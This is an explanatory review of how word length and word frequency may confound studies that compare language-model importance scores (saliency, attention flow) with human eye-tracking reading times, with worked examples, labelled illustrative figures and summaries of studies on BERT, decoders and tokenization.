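# Word length and word frequency as confounds in interpretability studies of language models

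## Reading times, importance scores, word length and word frequency

Interpretability research tries to explain how a machine-learning model arrives at its output. For language models, a common form of explanation is the importance score, which measures how much a word in the input matters to the output. Some researchers compare these scores with how long people look at each word while reading, and often find that people look longer at the words with high scores. But long words and rare words tend to have both high importance scores and long reading times, so word length and word frequency could produce this agreement by themselves. A third variable that influences two measured quantities, and so makes them correlate, is called a confound.

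A single short sentence is enough to see the difficulty: "The soup was seasoned with coriander."

| Word | Length (characters) | Frequency (per million words) | Reading time (ms, invented) | Share of reading time (from the invented times) | Importance score (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 3 | 53,700 | 90 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| soup | 4 | 14 | 240 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| was | 3 | 6,600 | 110 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
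| seasoned | 8 | 3 | 390 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| with | 4 | 7,100 | 120 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| coriander | 9 | 0.9 | 450 | 0.32 | 0.30 |

The word lengths and frequencies are real, and the other three columns contain made-up numbers of a realistic size, for illustration. The frequencies come from wordfreq, a software package that pools word counts from sources such as Wikipedia, books and Reddit. *Revisiting the Estimation of Unigram Surprisal in Computational Psycholinguistics* (Hopton, Re and colleagues, 2026) gives the wordfreq values for the example sentence on a logarithmic scale. The letter counts follow the reading times as well as the model's scores do, and counting letters takes no understanding. The close match between the last two columns is therefore not enough to show that the model and readers agree about which words matter.

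### What eye-tracking records

When people read, their gaze rests on one spot for a fraction of a second (a fixation), then jumps to another (a saccade). Readers fixate some words several times and skip many others, which get no fixation. Some saccades, called regressions, go backwards in the text. *OneStop* (Berzak, Malmaud and colleagues, 2025) is the largest public collection of such data for native readers of English. It contains recordings of 360 people reading *Guardian* articles. In ordinary reading, they never fixated 36% of the words, and they skipped 55% on the first pass through the text. Of the saccades that left a fixated word, 23% went backwards.

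Researchers boil this stream down to a few durations per word:

- First fixation duration is the length of the first fixation on the word. It averaged 194 milliseconds in OneStop.
- Gaze duration is the time from first entering the word to first leaving it, 215 milliseconds on average.
- Total reading time is the sum of all fixations on the word, including those after a regression, 307 milliseconds on average.

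Psychologists usually take first fixation duration to reflect the early stages of recognising a word, and total reading time to include the later work of fitting it into the sentence. The two measures also differ in how much they depend on word length. Berzak and colleagues found that, with frequency and predictability held constant, each additional letter was associated with 12.7 milliseconds more total reading time and 3.5 milliseconds more gaze duration, but half a millisecond less first fixation duration. Studies that compare readers with importance scores have mostly used total reading time, the measure that length affects most.

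Studies also differ in how they treat skipped words. Berzak and colleagues leave them out of their averages, whereas *Language Proficiency Assessment from Eye Movements in Naturalistic Passage Reading* (2026) counts them as zero. If half of all readers skip "with" and the other half look at it for 240 milliseconds, its average reading time is 240 milliseconds under the first convention and 120 under the second. Readers skip short and common words more than others, so counting skips as zero increases the difference in reading time between those words and long, rare ones. The invented times above count skips as zero.

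Slow readers spend longer on everything, so comparisons with models generally use relative fixation duration, the share of a sentence's total reading time spent on one word. In the table, "coriander" takes 450 of the sentence's 1,400 milliseconds, a share of 0.32. Hollenstein and Beinborn (2021), in *Relative Importance in Sentence Processing*, average these shares over readers. Morger, Brandl and colleagues (2022), in *A Cross-lingual Comparison of Human and Model Relative Word Importance*, average the milliseconds first and then rescale them to sum to 1, which gives slow readers somewhat more weight. With either method, a word's share also depends on the time spent on the other words in the sentence. If "salt" replaced "coriander" and took 250 milliseconds, the share of "soup" would rise from 0.17 to 0.20 even if its own reading time stayed the same.

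These durations are also proxies, because they don't measure attention or effort directly. In *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 2*, Hooge, Nuthmann and colleagues (2025) describe attention as a concept that researchers can only infer from something measurable, and they warn newcomers against letting the measure replace the concept.

### How a model's words get their scores

A language model turns each unit of its input into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a series of layers. At the end it assigns every entry in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. BERT, the model used in most studies on this subject, predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides of it.

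Saliency is an importance score computed from the size of a gradient. The gradient gives the rate at which an output changes as one nudges an input, so a large gradient marks an input to which the output is sensitive. Hollenstein and Beinborn hide one word at a time behind a mask. With word *i* masked, they take the logit of the correct word at that position and compute its gradient with respect to the vector of each input word *j*:

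$$s_{ij} = \lVert \nabla_{x_j} f_{t_i}(X_i) \rVert_2$$

Here $X_i$ is the input with word *i* masked, $t_i$ is the correct word, $f_{t_i}$ is its logit and $x_j$ is the vector of word *j*. The double bars stand for the Euclidean norm, which turns the gradient (itself a vector) into a single length. After rescaling, they add up the values over all the masked positions:

$$\text{importance of word } j = \sum_i s_{ij}$$

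To score "seasoned", one masks "soup" and measures how strongly a small change in the vector of "seasoned" affects the logit of "soup". One repeats this with other words masked, such as "with" and "coriander", and sums the results. A high total means that the model's predictions of the words in the sentence are sensitive to "seasoned", which is a narrower property than being important to the sentence's meaning.

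BERT and nearly all current language models are transformers. In each layer of a transformer, every position takes in information from the others, and the attention weight is the share it takes from each. A layer computes several sets of these weights in parallel, and researchers usually average them. A word then gets a high importance score if the other positions give it a lot of weight.

After the first layer, a position no longer holds just its own word. Its vector also contains information from the rest of the sentence, so the attention weight on the position of "soup" in a late layer doesn't measure attention to the word itself. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, measured this effect in a small six-layer transformer trained to decide whether a missing verb should be singular or plural, as in "the key to the cabinets ...". They replaced the input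 tokens one by one with a blank and recorded how much the probability of the right answer changed. The token ranking from this test had a correlation of 0.69 with the ranking from first-layer attention weights. The correlation was 0.10 for the second layer, −0.11 for the third and 0.29 for the last.

Their remedy, attention flow, treats the model as a network of pipes. Each attention weight is the capacity of a pipe between a position in one layer and a position in the layer below. Half of the capacity goes to the pipe leading straight down to the same position, because a transformer also carries each position's vector forward by a direct connection. An input word's score is the largest amount that could flow down to it from a chosen position near the top. A route with capacities 0.6 and 0.2 can carry only 0.2, the capacity of its narrowest pipe, and routes that share a pipe must divide its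 capacity. On the verb task, attention flow computed from the third layer or any higher layer correlated with the blanking test at about 0.70.

That result did not carry over to every model. For a version of BERT that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, Abnar and Zuidema compared the attention-based scores with input gradients and found a correlation of 0.09 for last-layer attention weights and 0.14 for attention flow. Two methods can thus rank the same words for the same model in nearly unrelated ways. *Generalized Attention Flow* (2025) later changed the method by setting the capacities in the flow network from gradients, or from attention weights multiplied by gradients. Because there are many importance scores, a match between readers and one of them reflects the scoring method as much as the model.

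GPT-style models predict each word only from the words before it, so early words can influence more predictions than later ones. Hollenstein and Beinborn expected saliency in such models to be disproportionately high at the start of a sentence. In *Comparing Eye-gaze and Transformer Attention Mechanisms in Reading Tasks*, Mouratidi and Poesio (2025) corrected for position when they computed attention flow for Llama 3.1-8B, a model of this type.

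### Frequency, surprisal and subword tokens

Word frequency is how often a word occurs in a large body of text. Because "the" is tens of thousands of times more common than "coriander", researchers put frequency on a logarithmic scale, often with the sign reversed so that rare words score high. The result is unigram surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability regardless of context:

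$$s_{\text{unigram}}(w) = -\log p(w)$$

Contextual surprisal uses the probability of the word given the words before it:

$$s_{\text{context}}(w_t) = -\log p(w_t \mid w_1 \ldots w_{t-1})$$

Surprisal theory ties the effort of processing a word to this second quantity, the word's surprisal in context (Kiegeland, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2026, *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory*).

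Hopton and colleagues compute contextual and unigram surprisal for two endings of "The soup was seasoned with". The multilingual model mGPT gives "salt" a contextual surprisal of 2.96 and "coriander" one of 8.58. If these are in bits (base-2 logarithms), the probabilities are about 13% and 0.3%. The unigram surprisals from wordfreq are 14.62 and 20.10, or roughly 40 occurrences per million words and fewer than one. Both words are far more likely in this context than in general.

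But "coriander" is 5.6 bits more surprising than "salt" in this sentence, and 5.5 bits more surprising regardless of context. On these figures, almost all of the in-context difference is a difference in how common the two words are. A measure of predictability in context can therefore largely reflect frequency. How much it does depends on how one estimates frequency. When Hopton and colleagues derived unigram surprisal from mGPT itself, the context-free gap between the two words grew to 11.9 bits, and the context appeared to help "coriander" much more than "salt".

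The two surprisals don't always rise and fall together either. "The" is the most common word in the sentence but has the highest contextual surprisal, 21.75, presumably because it comes first and nothing before it marks the text as English.

Word frequency also affects how many tokens a word is split into. Language models process text as subword tokens drawn from a fixed vocabulary. Roberts, Han and Albanie (2026), in *How Long Is a Piece of String?*, describe the usual way of building this vocabulary. An algorithm goes through a large corpus and repeatedly merges character sequences that often occur side by side, until the vocabulary is full. Common words end up as single tokens, while rare and long ones stay in pieces. For example, BERT's tokenizer breaks "antidisestablishmentarianism" into eight tokens. Roberts and colleagues found an average of between two and three tokens per word for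 English words picked at random from a large dictionary.

Reading data are recorded by the word, so researchers have to combine the values of a word's tokens. For surprisal, probability theory supplies the rule. The tokens' probabilities multiply, so their surprisals add. Importance scores have no such rule. Morger and colleagues add up the scores of a word's tokens, while Mouratidi and Poesio take the highest one. If a word has three tokens, each with an attention score of 0.05, it gets 0.15 by the first method and 0.05 by the second. Adding therefore favors words that are split, which are the long and rare ones. This affects few words in ordinary prose, but they are among the longest and rarest. *Clozing the Gap* (2026) reports that GPT-2's tokenizer split between 1.9% and 5.9% of the words in three collections of reading data.

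Frequent words tend to be short, a regularity that linguists call Zipf's law of abbreviation. *Direct and indirect evidence of compression of word lengths* (2023) confirms it for writing and speech, with length in speech measured as duration, in 46 languages from 14 families. A rival proposal was that word length correlates more strongly with predictability in context than with frequency, but *The optimality of word lengths* (2022) reports that the correlation with predictability is weaker and absent from some of the languages tested. In the soup sentence, the rank correlation between length and frequency is −0.85. English also has short rare words ("ebb") and long common ones ("government"), and any attempt to separate the effects of length and frequency relies on words like these.

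### Correlation, explained variance and cause

Most of the comparisons between models and readers use Spearman correlation, which depends only on order. Here it measures how well the ranking of words by reading time matches their ranking by importance score. A value of 1 means the same order, −1 means the reverse, and 0 means no relation. In the table, the two rankings differ only in that "The" and "was" swap places, and the correlation is 0.94. The correlation between word length and reading time is 0.97.

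Explained variance, or R squared, is the fraction of the variation in one quantity that a fitted equation, usually a straight line, accounts for. In the invented data, a line through the importance scores accounts for 97% of the variation in relative fixation duration, and a line through the word lengths accounts for 93%. Because R squared depends on the shape of the relationship, it can differ from the Spearman correlation. If reading time doubled with every step up in the score, the Spearman correlation would be 1, but a straight line would miss much of the pattern. Morger and colleagues report both statistics, and take logarithms before fitting their lines because all of their variables are heavily skewed.

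Neither statistic shows *why* reading times and importance scores correlate. Explaining that requires assumptions about causes, which a diagram can make clear. In this one, an arrow runs from word length to reading time and another from word length to the importance score. The first is easy to justify, since a longer word has more letters to take in. The second is indirect, because a transformer does not process length explicitly. Longer words tend to be rarer and to be split into several tokens, and these properties can affect the score. Even with no arrow between reading time and score, the two will still correlate. Length is then a confound, and the remedy is to control for it, for instance by comparing words of equal length.

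The causal structure may instead be a chain, in which a person's experience of a language affects their sense of how common each word is, and that sense affects reading time. The sense of frequency is then a mediator, a variable on the causal path between two others. Controlling for a mediator removes part of the effect one wanted to measure. *Statistical causal inference methods for observational research in PER* (2023), a primer for physics education researchers, gives an example in which one variable raises another by 0.35 directly and by a further 0.13 through a mediator (0.2 × 0.65), for a total of 0.48. A regression that includes the mediator returns 0.35, which is correct for the direct effect but more than a quarter below the total.

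Length fits the diagram of a confound fairly well, but whether frequency does depends on the research question. Frequency is a nuisance, like length, when researchers want to know whether a model responds to what a word contributes to a particular sentence. But if they want to know whether the model has learned the same expectations about language as a reader has, controlling for frequency removes part of the answer, because knowing which words are common is one of those expectations.

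Mouratidi and Poesio argue that a correlation between importance scores and reading times is not sufficient evidence of a deeper likeness between model and human processing if it comes mainly from surface features such as word length and frequency. Morger and colleagues add that agreement with reading times measures how well a scoring method mimics human behaviour, but does not show whether the method correctly describes the model's inner workings.

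## The view that models and readers weigh the same words

Readers skip words they can predict and linger on others. Researchers who hold this view use the time spent on a word to approximate how much it matters to the reader. If a model's importance scores correlate with those times, they infer that the model relies on the same words.

Hollenstein and Beinborn were, to their knowledge, the first to use saliency to compare which words matter to models and to readers. They define a word's importance as the processing effort it demands relative to the rest of the sentence. A word can demand effort because it is central to the sentence's meaning, new to the reader or hard to fit into the grammar. They argue that a language model should represent importance in a general form if it is to provide a good basis for many tasks, since different tasks depend on different words. Emotional adjectives matter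 most in judging whether a review is favorable, for example, while function words such as "the" and "of" matter in detecting plagiarism from an author's style.

Agreement would be striking because BERT learned from text alone, without eye-tracking data, so a match with readers has to come from something in the language itself. The influence of frequency also counts less against this view than it may seem to. Hollenstein and Beinborn write that readers often skip very common words because these carry almost no meaning, so a low score for "the" may correctly reflect how little meaning it carries. They do not conclude that BERT understands what it processes, and they write that purely text-based models "clearly miss important aspects of language understanding".

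### The first comparison with saliency

Hollenstein and Beinborn used two collections of English reading data. For GECO, 14 native speakers read a whole novel, Agatha Christie's *The Mysterious Affair at Styles*. For ZuCo, 30 native speakers read separate sentences from film reviews and Wikipedia. GECO supplied 4,926 sentences averaging 12.7 words, and ZuCo supplied 924 averaging 19.5 words.

They scored the words with BERT and two lighter variants: DistilBERT, a smaller network trained to reproduce BERT's output, and ALBERT, whose layers share one set of parameters. For each model, they computed saliency by masking one word at a time and also extracted the last layer's attention weights. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between each measure and relative fixation duration within each sentence, and averaged the results over sentences.

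| Importance score | Corpus | BERT | DistilBERT | ALBERT | Shuffled scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | GECO | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| Saliency | ZuCo | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.00 |
| Last-layer attention | GECO | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.00 |
| Last-layer attention | ZuCo | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.00 |

Saliency matched readers' weighting of words far better than last-layer attention did, and Hollenstein and Beinborn suggest it could be the more cognitively plausible way to interpret a language model.

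The correlation varied widely between sentences. Its standard deviation was about 0.22 in ZuCo and 0.39 in GECO, so a GECO sentence one standard deviation below BERT's average had a correlation of only 0.15. Some of this spread comes from short sentences. The correlation between two unrelated rankings varies around zero with a standard deviation of 0.29 for 13 words and 0.5 for five. A single sentence is therefore weak evidence either way, but the averages are much steadier because they rest on hundreds or thousands of sentences.

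The last column of the table comes from a test against chance. Hollenstein and Beinborn shuffled the model's scores among the words of each sentence 100 times and averaged the resulting correlations, which came to zero everywhere. The agreement is therefore not due to chance, but the test cannot rule out much else. Shuffling separates a score from everything about its word, including length, frequency and word class as well as meaning, so the average falls to about zero for any set of scores, good or bad. Shuffling the letter counts in the soup sentence would likewise bring their correlation with the reading times from 0.97 to an average of about zero. Any property that affects both readers and the model would pass this test. Hollenstein and Beinborn reported how strongly the model's scores and the reading times each correlate with length and frequency, but they did not remove either influence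 from the correlation between the two.

Their breakdown by word class gives the view some independent support. Both readers and BERT gave more weight to content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives) than to function words. Since function words are mostly short and common, length and frequency could produce that split on their own. But the highest values were for interjections such as "Oh", which has only two letters, so length cannot be the whole explanation. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) reports a similar order for gradient-based and related scores in three language models, with interjections at the top and words such as "of" and "in" at the bottom, but it compares the scores with brain recordings rather than eye movements.

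### Other languages and other scores

Morger and colleagues extended the comparison to Dutch, German and Russian, using a separate BERT model for each language and one multilingual BERT. Correlations reached about 0.8 for German textbook passages, and about 0.5 for Russian sentences and for the Christie novel in English and Dutch. In most of the single-language models, attention flow and first-layer attention agreed with readers about as well as saliency did, but last-layer attention still agreed only weakly.

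The choice of text seemed to matter more than the language. Results were similar for English and Dutch readers of the same novel but differed considerably between the two English corpora. The German passages also had the longest words, averaging 6.5 characters, compared with 4.5 to 5.7 in the other corpora. Morger and colleagues examined length and frequency in separate regressions, but the correlations given here are not adjusted for either.

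First-layer attention performs well, but this only partly supports the view. At that stage the model has not yet combined the words, so the weights can reflect which words occur together but not what they mean in combination.

Bensemann, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Eye Gaze and Self-attention*, found the same pattern on a larger scale. They tested 31 variants of 11 models on six collections of English reading data, and the first layer matched readers best in 66% of cases. Model size made no significant difference, and the two sizes of BERT (110 million and 340 million parameters) gave very similar results. Training did matter, as BERT matched readers more closely than RoBERTa, which has the same architecture but was trained for longer and on more text. RoBERTa outperforms BERT on many language tasks, so better models do not necessarily match readers more closely.

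For lowercase BERT, the first-layer correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.82. The high values are not comparable with those of Hollenstein and Beinborn, because Bensemann and colleagues computed each word's share of its sentence's attention and reading time, then pooled all the words of a text. A word in a three-word sentence gets a large share of both just because the totals are divided among few words. When they computed the shares by paragraph instead, many of the correlations became much weaker. They did not control for word length or frequency.

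The lowest value, 0.32, came from a ZuCo task in which a question stayed on the screen while people read. When the same people read normally, the value was 0.72. The model had no access to the question, so its scores could not reflect what the readers were looking for.

### Reading with a task

If importance scores capture what matters for a purpose, a model trained for a task should agree best with people who read for the same task. Brandl, Eberle and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Do Transformer Models Show Similar Attention Patterns to Task-Specific Human Gaze?* with ZuCo data from 12 people. The readers judged the sentiment of film reviews or looked for a particular relation between the people and things named in Wikipedia sentences.

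This study also used stronger baselines than shuffling. One was unigram surprisal, calculated from word counts in the British National Corpus. Another was the E-Z Reader, a model of eye movements that psychologists built by hand from assumptions about factors such as predictability and typical saccade length. The table gives the average correlations within sentences.

| Source of the scores | Film reviews | Wikipedia |
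|---|---|---|
| Unigram surprisal | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| E-Z Reader | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| BERT, attention flow | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| RoBERTa, attention flow | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| T5, attention flow | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| BERT, last-layer attention | 0.11 | 0.09 |

On film reviews, a list of word frequencies matched readers' weighting of words as well as BERT did. On Wikipedia, BERT beat the list by 0.15, but RoBERTa and T5 (a model that turns one text into another) did no better than the list. Proper names may explain part of BERT's lead. They are rare in the British National Corpus, and Brandl and colleagues note that the frequency list gives them too much weight.

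A baseline like this is more informative than shuffling, but it does not control for frequency. BERT's 0.61 could include everything frequency contributes plus something more, or the two could overlap only partly. Brandl and colleagues also report that the correlations were stable across word lengths, which gives the view some support. The frequency list's correlations were stable too, however, so this check does not distinguish BERT from frequency.

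Their results within individual word classes show weaker agreement. On film reviews, the correlation between attention flow and reading times was 0.16 among nouns, 0.16 among verbs and 0.12 among proper nouns. Correlations tend to shrink among similar words, because those words vary less. Even so, the gap between these figures and the overall correlation of about 0.6 suggests that much of the agreement comes from distinguishing content words from function words, and less from ranking the content words.

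Training BERT further on the two tasks did not bring its attention flow closer to the readers. For 48 Wikipedia sentences, ZuCo also has recordings of ordinary reading. BERT's attention flow correlated more strongly with ordinary reading (0.69) than with task reading (0.62). The two kinds of human reading correlated with each other at 0.72, only slightly more than BERT did with ordinary reading.

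Wu, Bolliger and colleagues (2024), in *An Eye Opener Regarding Task-Based Text Gradient Saliency*, used a different saliency score and got a different result. They objected that masking repeatedly shows the model an incomplete sentence, while people see the whole sentence. So they had each model do the readers' task on the full text, and computed saliency from the gradient of the correct answer. For film reviews, further training on the task raised the correlation from 0.55 to 0.61 for the smaller BERT and from 0.40 to 0.49 for the smaller GPT-2, but did not raise it for the larger BERT.

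Wu and colleagues also scored untrained networks with random parameters. The untrained small BERT still reached 0.24 on film reviews and 0.08 on Wikipedia. The tokenizer may be one source of this agreement, since adding up the scores of subword tokens favors long and rare words even before training. The rise from 0.24 to 0.55 after training shows that BERT learned something from text that brings its scores closer to how readers weigh words. That could include word frequency, which models also learn from text, and the study did not control for frequency or length.

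### Individual readers

Most comparisons average over readers, which raises the agreement between model and readers. For the small BERT trained on film reviews, Wu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.61 with the readers' average, but the correlation with individual readers was only 0.41 on average. Averaging removes individual differences and leaves what readers share, which could be a judgment of importance or a common response to long words.

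In *Every word counts*, Brandl and Hollenstein (2022) computed a separate correlation between model and reader for each participant, for native speakers of 13 languages. With first-layer attention from multilingual BERT, the correlations ranged from 0.27 for English to 0.57 for Greek. Native readers who skipped more words agreed less with the model (a correlation of −0.41). Among participants who read English as a second language, those with better vocabulary scores also agreed less with the model (−0.42).

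This fits poorly with the view, since skilled readers should be better judges of which words matter. A more mundane explanation is that a reader who skips half of the words leaves them all tied at zero, so there is less of a ranking for importance scores to match. Brandl and Hollenstein attribute the pattern to depth of reading and note that skipping depends partly on word length, but they did not control for length or frequency.

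### Decoders and newer models

The 2021 and 2022 studies used almost entirely encoders, which take in the whole text at once, as BERT does. The largest had about 1.5 billion parameters, and all of them are now several generations old. Current chatbots descend from GPT-style models, also called decoders. Wu and colleagues included three decoders (two sizes of GPT-2 and OPT), which agreed with readers somewhat less on average than the encoders did.

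In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to chatbot answers. They recorded the reading times of 24 people who read two answers to the same prompt and chose the better one. They compared these times with attention weights in BERT and RoBERTa, in the decoders Phi 1.5, Mistral 7B and several versions of Llama 2 and 3, and in three reward models, which predict which answers people will prefer.

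The encoders agreed with readers more than the decoders did. Their agreement was highest in the first layer, while most of the decoders peaked in their middle and upper layers. This difference is relevant to the view that models and readers weigh the same words, because the upper layers work with information from the whole preceding text. Training a model to follow instructions did not consistently increase its agreement with readers, and the Llama 3 models agreed with readers less than Llama 2 did. The reward models agreed more when they received the prompt together with the answer, as the readers had.

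The reading times are noisy because at most three people read any one answer. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues also used whichever layer agreed best with readers for each model, which inflates the agreement for every model. The attention scores may put decoders at a disadvantage, because only later positions can give weight to a word. Bensemann and colleagues had left decoders out for this reason. Mouratidi and Poesio, who examined raw attention, attention flow and saliency, also found lower correlations for a decoder than for an encoder. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues found that longer words took longer to read, but they did not control for length or frequency when they compared models with readers.

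Work from 2026 does use stricter tests, but on other quantities inside the models:

- *Energy-Based Transformers as Predictors of Reading Difficulty* (2026) starts from a regression that already contains word length, word position and the frequencies of single words and word pairs. It then adds "energy", a number that a special type of transformer computes as it processes text. In one corpus, energy improved the prediction of reading times beyond what surprisal and the spread of attention could account for.
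- Yamamoto, Isono and colleagues (2026), in *Timesteps of Mamba Align with Human Reading Times*, studied Mamba, a model that carries a running memory forward from word to word instead of using attention. Each update of that memory has a step size, which depends on the input. The step size predicted reading times even with surprisal and other known predictors held constant.
- *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) covers ten models and eight English reading corpora. Words that a model settles on only in its later layers took people longer to read than equally surprising words that it settles on earlier.

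These findings favor a broader version of the view, in which some internal quantities of language models are related to human reading beyond what the familiar predictors explain. But none of the three quantities is an importance score, because none measures how much a word matters to the model's output. No study appears to have compared importance scores from a current model with reading times while controlling for both word length and frequency. The lower values for decoders give some reason to doubt that the agreement found for BERT extends to current models.

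### Resembling readers and describing the model

Researchers call a score faithful if it accurately reflects what the model used to reach its output. Comparing scores with reading times tests only whether the scores resemble human reading, even when the comparison controls well for word length and frequency. To test faithfulness, researchers have to change the model's input and observe what happens to the output.

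Brandl and colleagues compared word-importance scores with readers and also tested them on models. They gave BERT models trained for the two reading tasks the words of each sentence step by step, highest score first, and recorded the probability of the correct answer. If a score identifies the words the model relies on, the probability should rise quickly. Adding the rarest words first worked worse than adding words at random, even though rarity had agreed with readers at 0.64 and 0.46. The best orders came from two small networks trained from scratch on the tasks. One of them, a convolutional network, had agreed with readers at only 0.26 and 0.18. Its scores were concentrated on a few words, which may explain part of its success. Still, between rarity and the convolutional network, the score that agreed more with readers did worse on the model test.

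When a model works differently from a person, there is no reason to expect a faithful importance score to match where readers look. Suppose a model classifies a film review as favorable whenever it ends in an exclamation mark. A faithful score would put all the weight on that mark, which readers hardly look at, so it would agree with them poorly. A score that only tracked word length would agree with readers well, even though word length plays no part in the model's decision.

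A single paper can conflate the two claims. Morger and colleagues take last-layer attention's weak agreement with readers as support for the criticism of attention weights as explanations, and attention flow's strong agreement as evidence for using it. Their own caveat that such comparisons do not test faithfulness is sounder. The case against last-layer attention has to rest on tests of the model itself, such as Abnar and Zuidema's blanking test.

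## The view that length and frequency produce the agreement

On this view, long and rare words have long reading times and high importance scores for unrelated reasons. Readers take longer to see and recognise these words, while technical features of models and scoring methods raise their importance scores. The resulting correlation is not evidence that a model and its readers agree about which words matter.

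In the sentence "A spokesperson said the tablets were not safe," the word "not" decides the meaning, but it is short and very common, so many readers will skip it. They will spend longer on "spokesperson", although dropping that word would lose little. If a scoring method favors long words, it will also rank "spokesperson" above "not". Its ranking will then agree with the readers' even though both put the less important word first.

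### Why long and rare words take longer to read

*Oculomotor Behavior of L2 Readers with Typologically Distant L1 Background* calls word length, word frequency and predictability in context the "Big Three" effects on eye movements.

Word length affects reading time largely through eyesight. Readers see letters sharply only near the point of fixation, so they may need a second fixation to see the end of a long word. A long word also pushes the next word farther away, so they see less of it in advance. In the OneStop data, extra letters lengthened total reading time but not the first fixation, so the added time must come from further fixations. At 12.7 milliseconds per letter, the five extra letters in "coriander" compared with "soup" add about 64 milliseconds.

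*Eye movement corpora in Adyghe and Russian*, a study of bilinguals reading sentences, supports this account. In its regression models, the coefficients for word length are 0.54 for fixating a word repeatedly, −0.50 for fixating it exactly once and −0.34 for skipping it. If these are log-odds, as is usual for such outcomes, each additional unit of length raises the odds of repeated fixation by about 70% and lowers the odds of skipping by about 30%. The coefficient is 0.10 for both gaze duration and total reading time, which would mean roughly 10% more time per unit if the durations were log-transformed.

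Whether readers skip a word depends much more on its length than on its frequency. *Linguistic processes do not beat visuo-motor constraints* reports that the skipping rate dropped steeply as words got longer, but differed only slightly between frequent and rare words of the same length. Frequency had a clearer effect when the eyes started within about eight letters of the word, presumably close enough for the reader to recognise it in advance. In *Cuentos*, a large corpus of Spanish stories, both properties affected skipping, and length mattered less for frequent words than for rare ones.

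Readers recognise frequent words faster. *Eyettention II* (Deng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes how two influential computational models of reading account for this effect. In the E-Z Reader, preparation for the next eye movement begins after a first familiarity check on the current word, which finishes sooner for frequent and predictable words. In SWIFT, an internal timer triggers eye movements, and difficulty in processing a word delays the timer. Rare words therefore get longer fixations in both models.

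Deng and colleagues also estimated the effects of length, frequency and surprisal together, for English and Chinese readers. All three affected reading times in both languages, but in English the effect of frequency was harder to detect. They simulated experiments with 50 items and 80 readers, using a model that closely imitates human eye movements. The effect of length was statistically significant in more than 80% of the simulated experiments, while the effect of frequency was significant in 40% to 70% for the later reading-time measures. Part of the reason may be that the regression also included surprisal, which overlaps with frequency.

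These effects also occur in languages other than English. Kuperman, Schroeder and Gnetov (2024) found that the effects of length and frequency on fixation durations and skipping were very similar in size across the languages they compared. Some theories of word recognition predict that the effects should differ, because languages vary in how regularly their spelling represents sound.

The effects of word length and frequency vary between groups of readers, so how closely reading times follow length in a corpus depends partly on who took part. *Presenting the Signers’ Eye-movements in English Reading (SEER) Corpus* compares deaf people who learned to sign early with hearing people who do not sign. Word length affected the deaf readers more on almost every measure. Word frequency had a stronger effect on their fixation durations but a weaker effect on whether they skipped words.

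### How splitting words into tokens raises their scores

A transformer receives text as a sequence of token numbers, which do not encode how many letters a word has. Deng and colleagues, whose model has to imitate human readers, supply word length as a separate input alongside the vectors from a language model. If importance scores correlate with word length, the correlation must come from some other property that correlates with length.

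One candidate is the number of subword tokens in a word, which tends to be higher for rare words. Roberts and colleagues measured this for the 10,000 most frequent English words and found that rarer words take more tokens on average. With the tokenizers of Claude and Gemini, the average is well below 1.3 tokens per word (0.75 words per token) among the 5,000 most frequent words and approaches that figure only near the ten-thousandth.

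Morger and colleagues score a word by adding up the scores of its tokens. This favors words that are split into several tokens, because saliency and attention weights are never negative and each extra token can only raise the total. The more recent *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* also adds up token scores.

The choice of method can reverse the order of two words. In this example, both the scores and the way "coriander" splits are invented:

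| Word | Token scores | Sum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| soup | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| cor + iand + er | 0.10, 0.06, 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

Adding the token scores ranks "coriander" above "soup", although each of its tokens scores lower than "soup". Taking the mean or the maximum ranks "soup" higher. If every token in a sentence has the same score, the sum ranks words only by their number of tokens.

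Taking the maximum reduces the advantage of split words but does not remove it, because the highest of several values tends to be higher than a single value. If token scores were independent random numbers between 0 and 1, a one-token word would average 0.5 by any of the three methods. A three-token word would average 1.5 by the sum, 0.75 by the maximum and 0.5 by the mean.

The mean is not always the right choice, though. If each of three tokens matters to the output, the word matters more than any one of them, and the mean doesn't reflect this. For saliency, one can also treat the gradients of a word's tokens as one long vector and take its norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared token scores. That gives "coriander" 0.13 in the example, just below "soup". When the tokens have equal scores, this norm grows with the square root of their number, so it favors words with more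 tokens less than the sum does.

Adding token scores also makes the result depend on the tokenizer. Roberts and colleagues found that "antidisestablishmentarianism" takes four tokens in one model and nine in another. If every token had the same score, the word's total would be more than twice as large in the second model.

Masking could increase the advantage of split words. Masking one token of "coriander" leaves the word's other two tokens as strong clues to it, and the prediction may be especially sensitive to them. They would then receive high saliency for helping to complete their own word. Masking all of a word's tokens at once could test this conjecture.

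In ordinary English, however, splitting affects few words and can account for only a small part of the agreement. In the collections of reading data mentioned earlier, GPT-2's tokenizer split at most 5.9% of words, or about one word in a sentence of 20. If that word came first in both the readers' ranking and the model's, and the two rankings of the other 19 words were unrelated, the Spearman correlation would average 0.14. BERT's saliency reached 0.68 in ZuCo, where sentences average about 20 words. BERT's vocabulary is smaller than GPT-2's and may split somewhat more words, and German textbooks should be more strongly affected because of their long compounds.

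### What frequency does to vectors, gradients and attention

Frequency could also affect the scores of single-token words, because a model is trained on more examples of common tokens than of rare ones. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reviews evidence of frequency effects at several levels of language models. For example, some attention mechanisms copy sequences from earlier in the text, and they work less well on rare tokens even though the copying rule is the same for every token.

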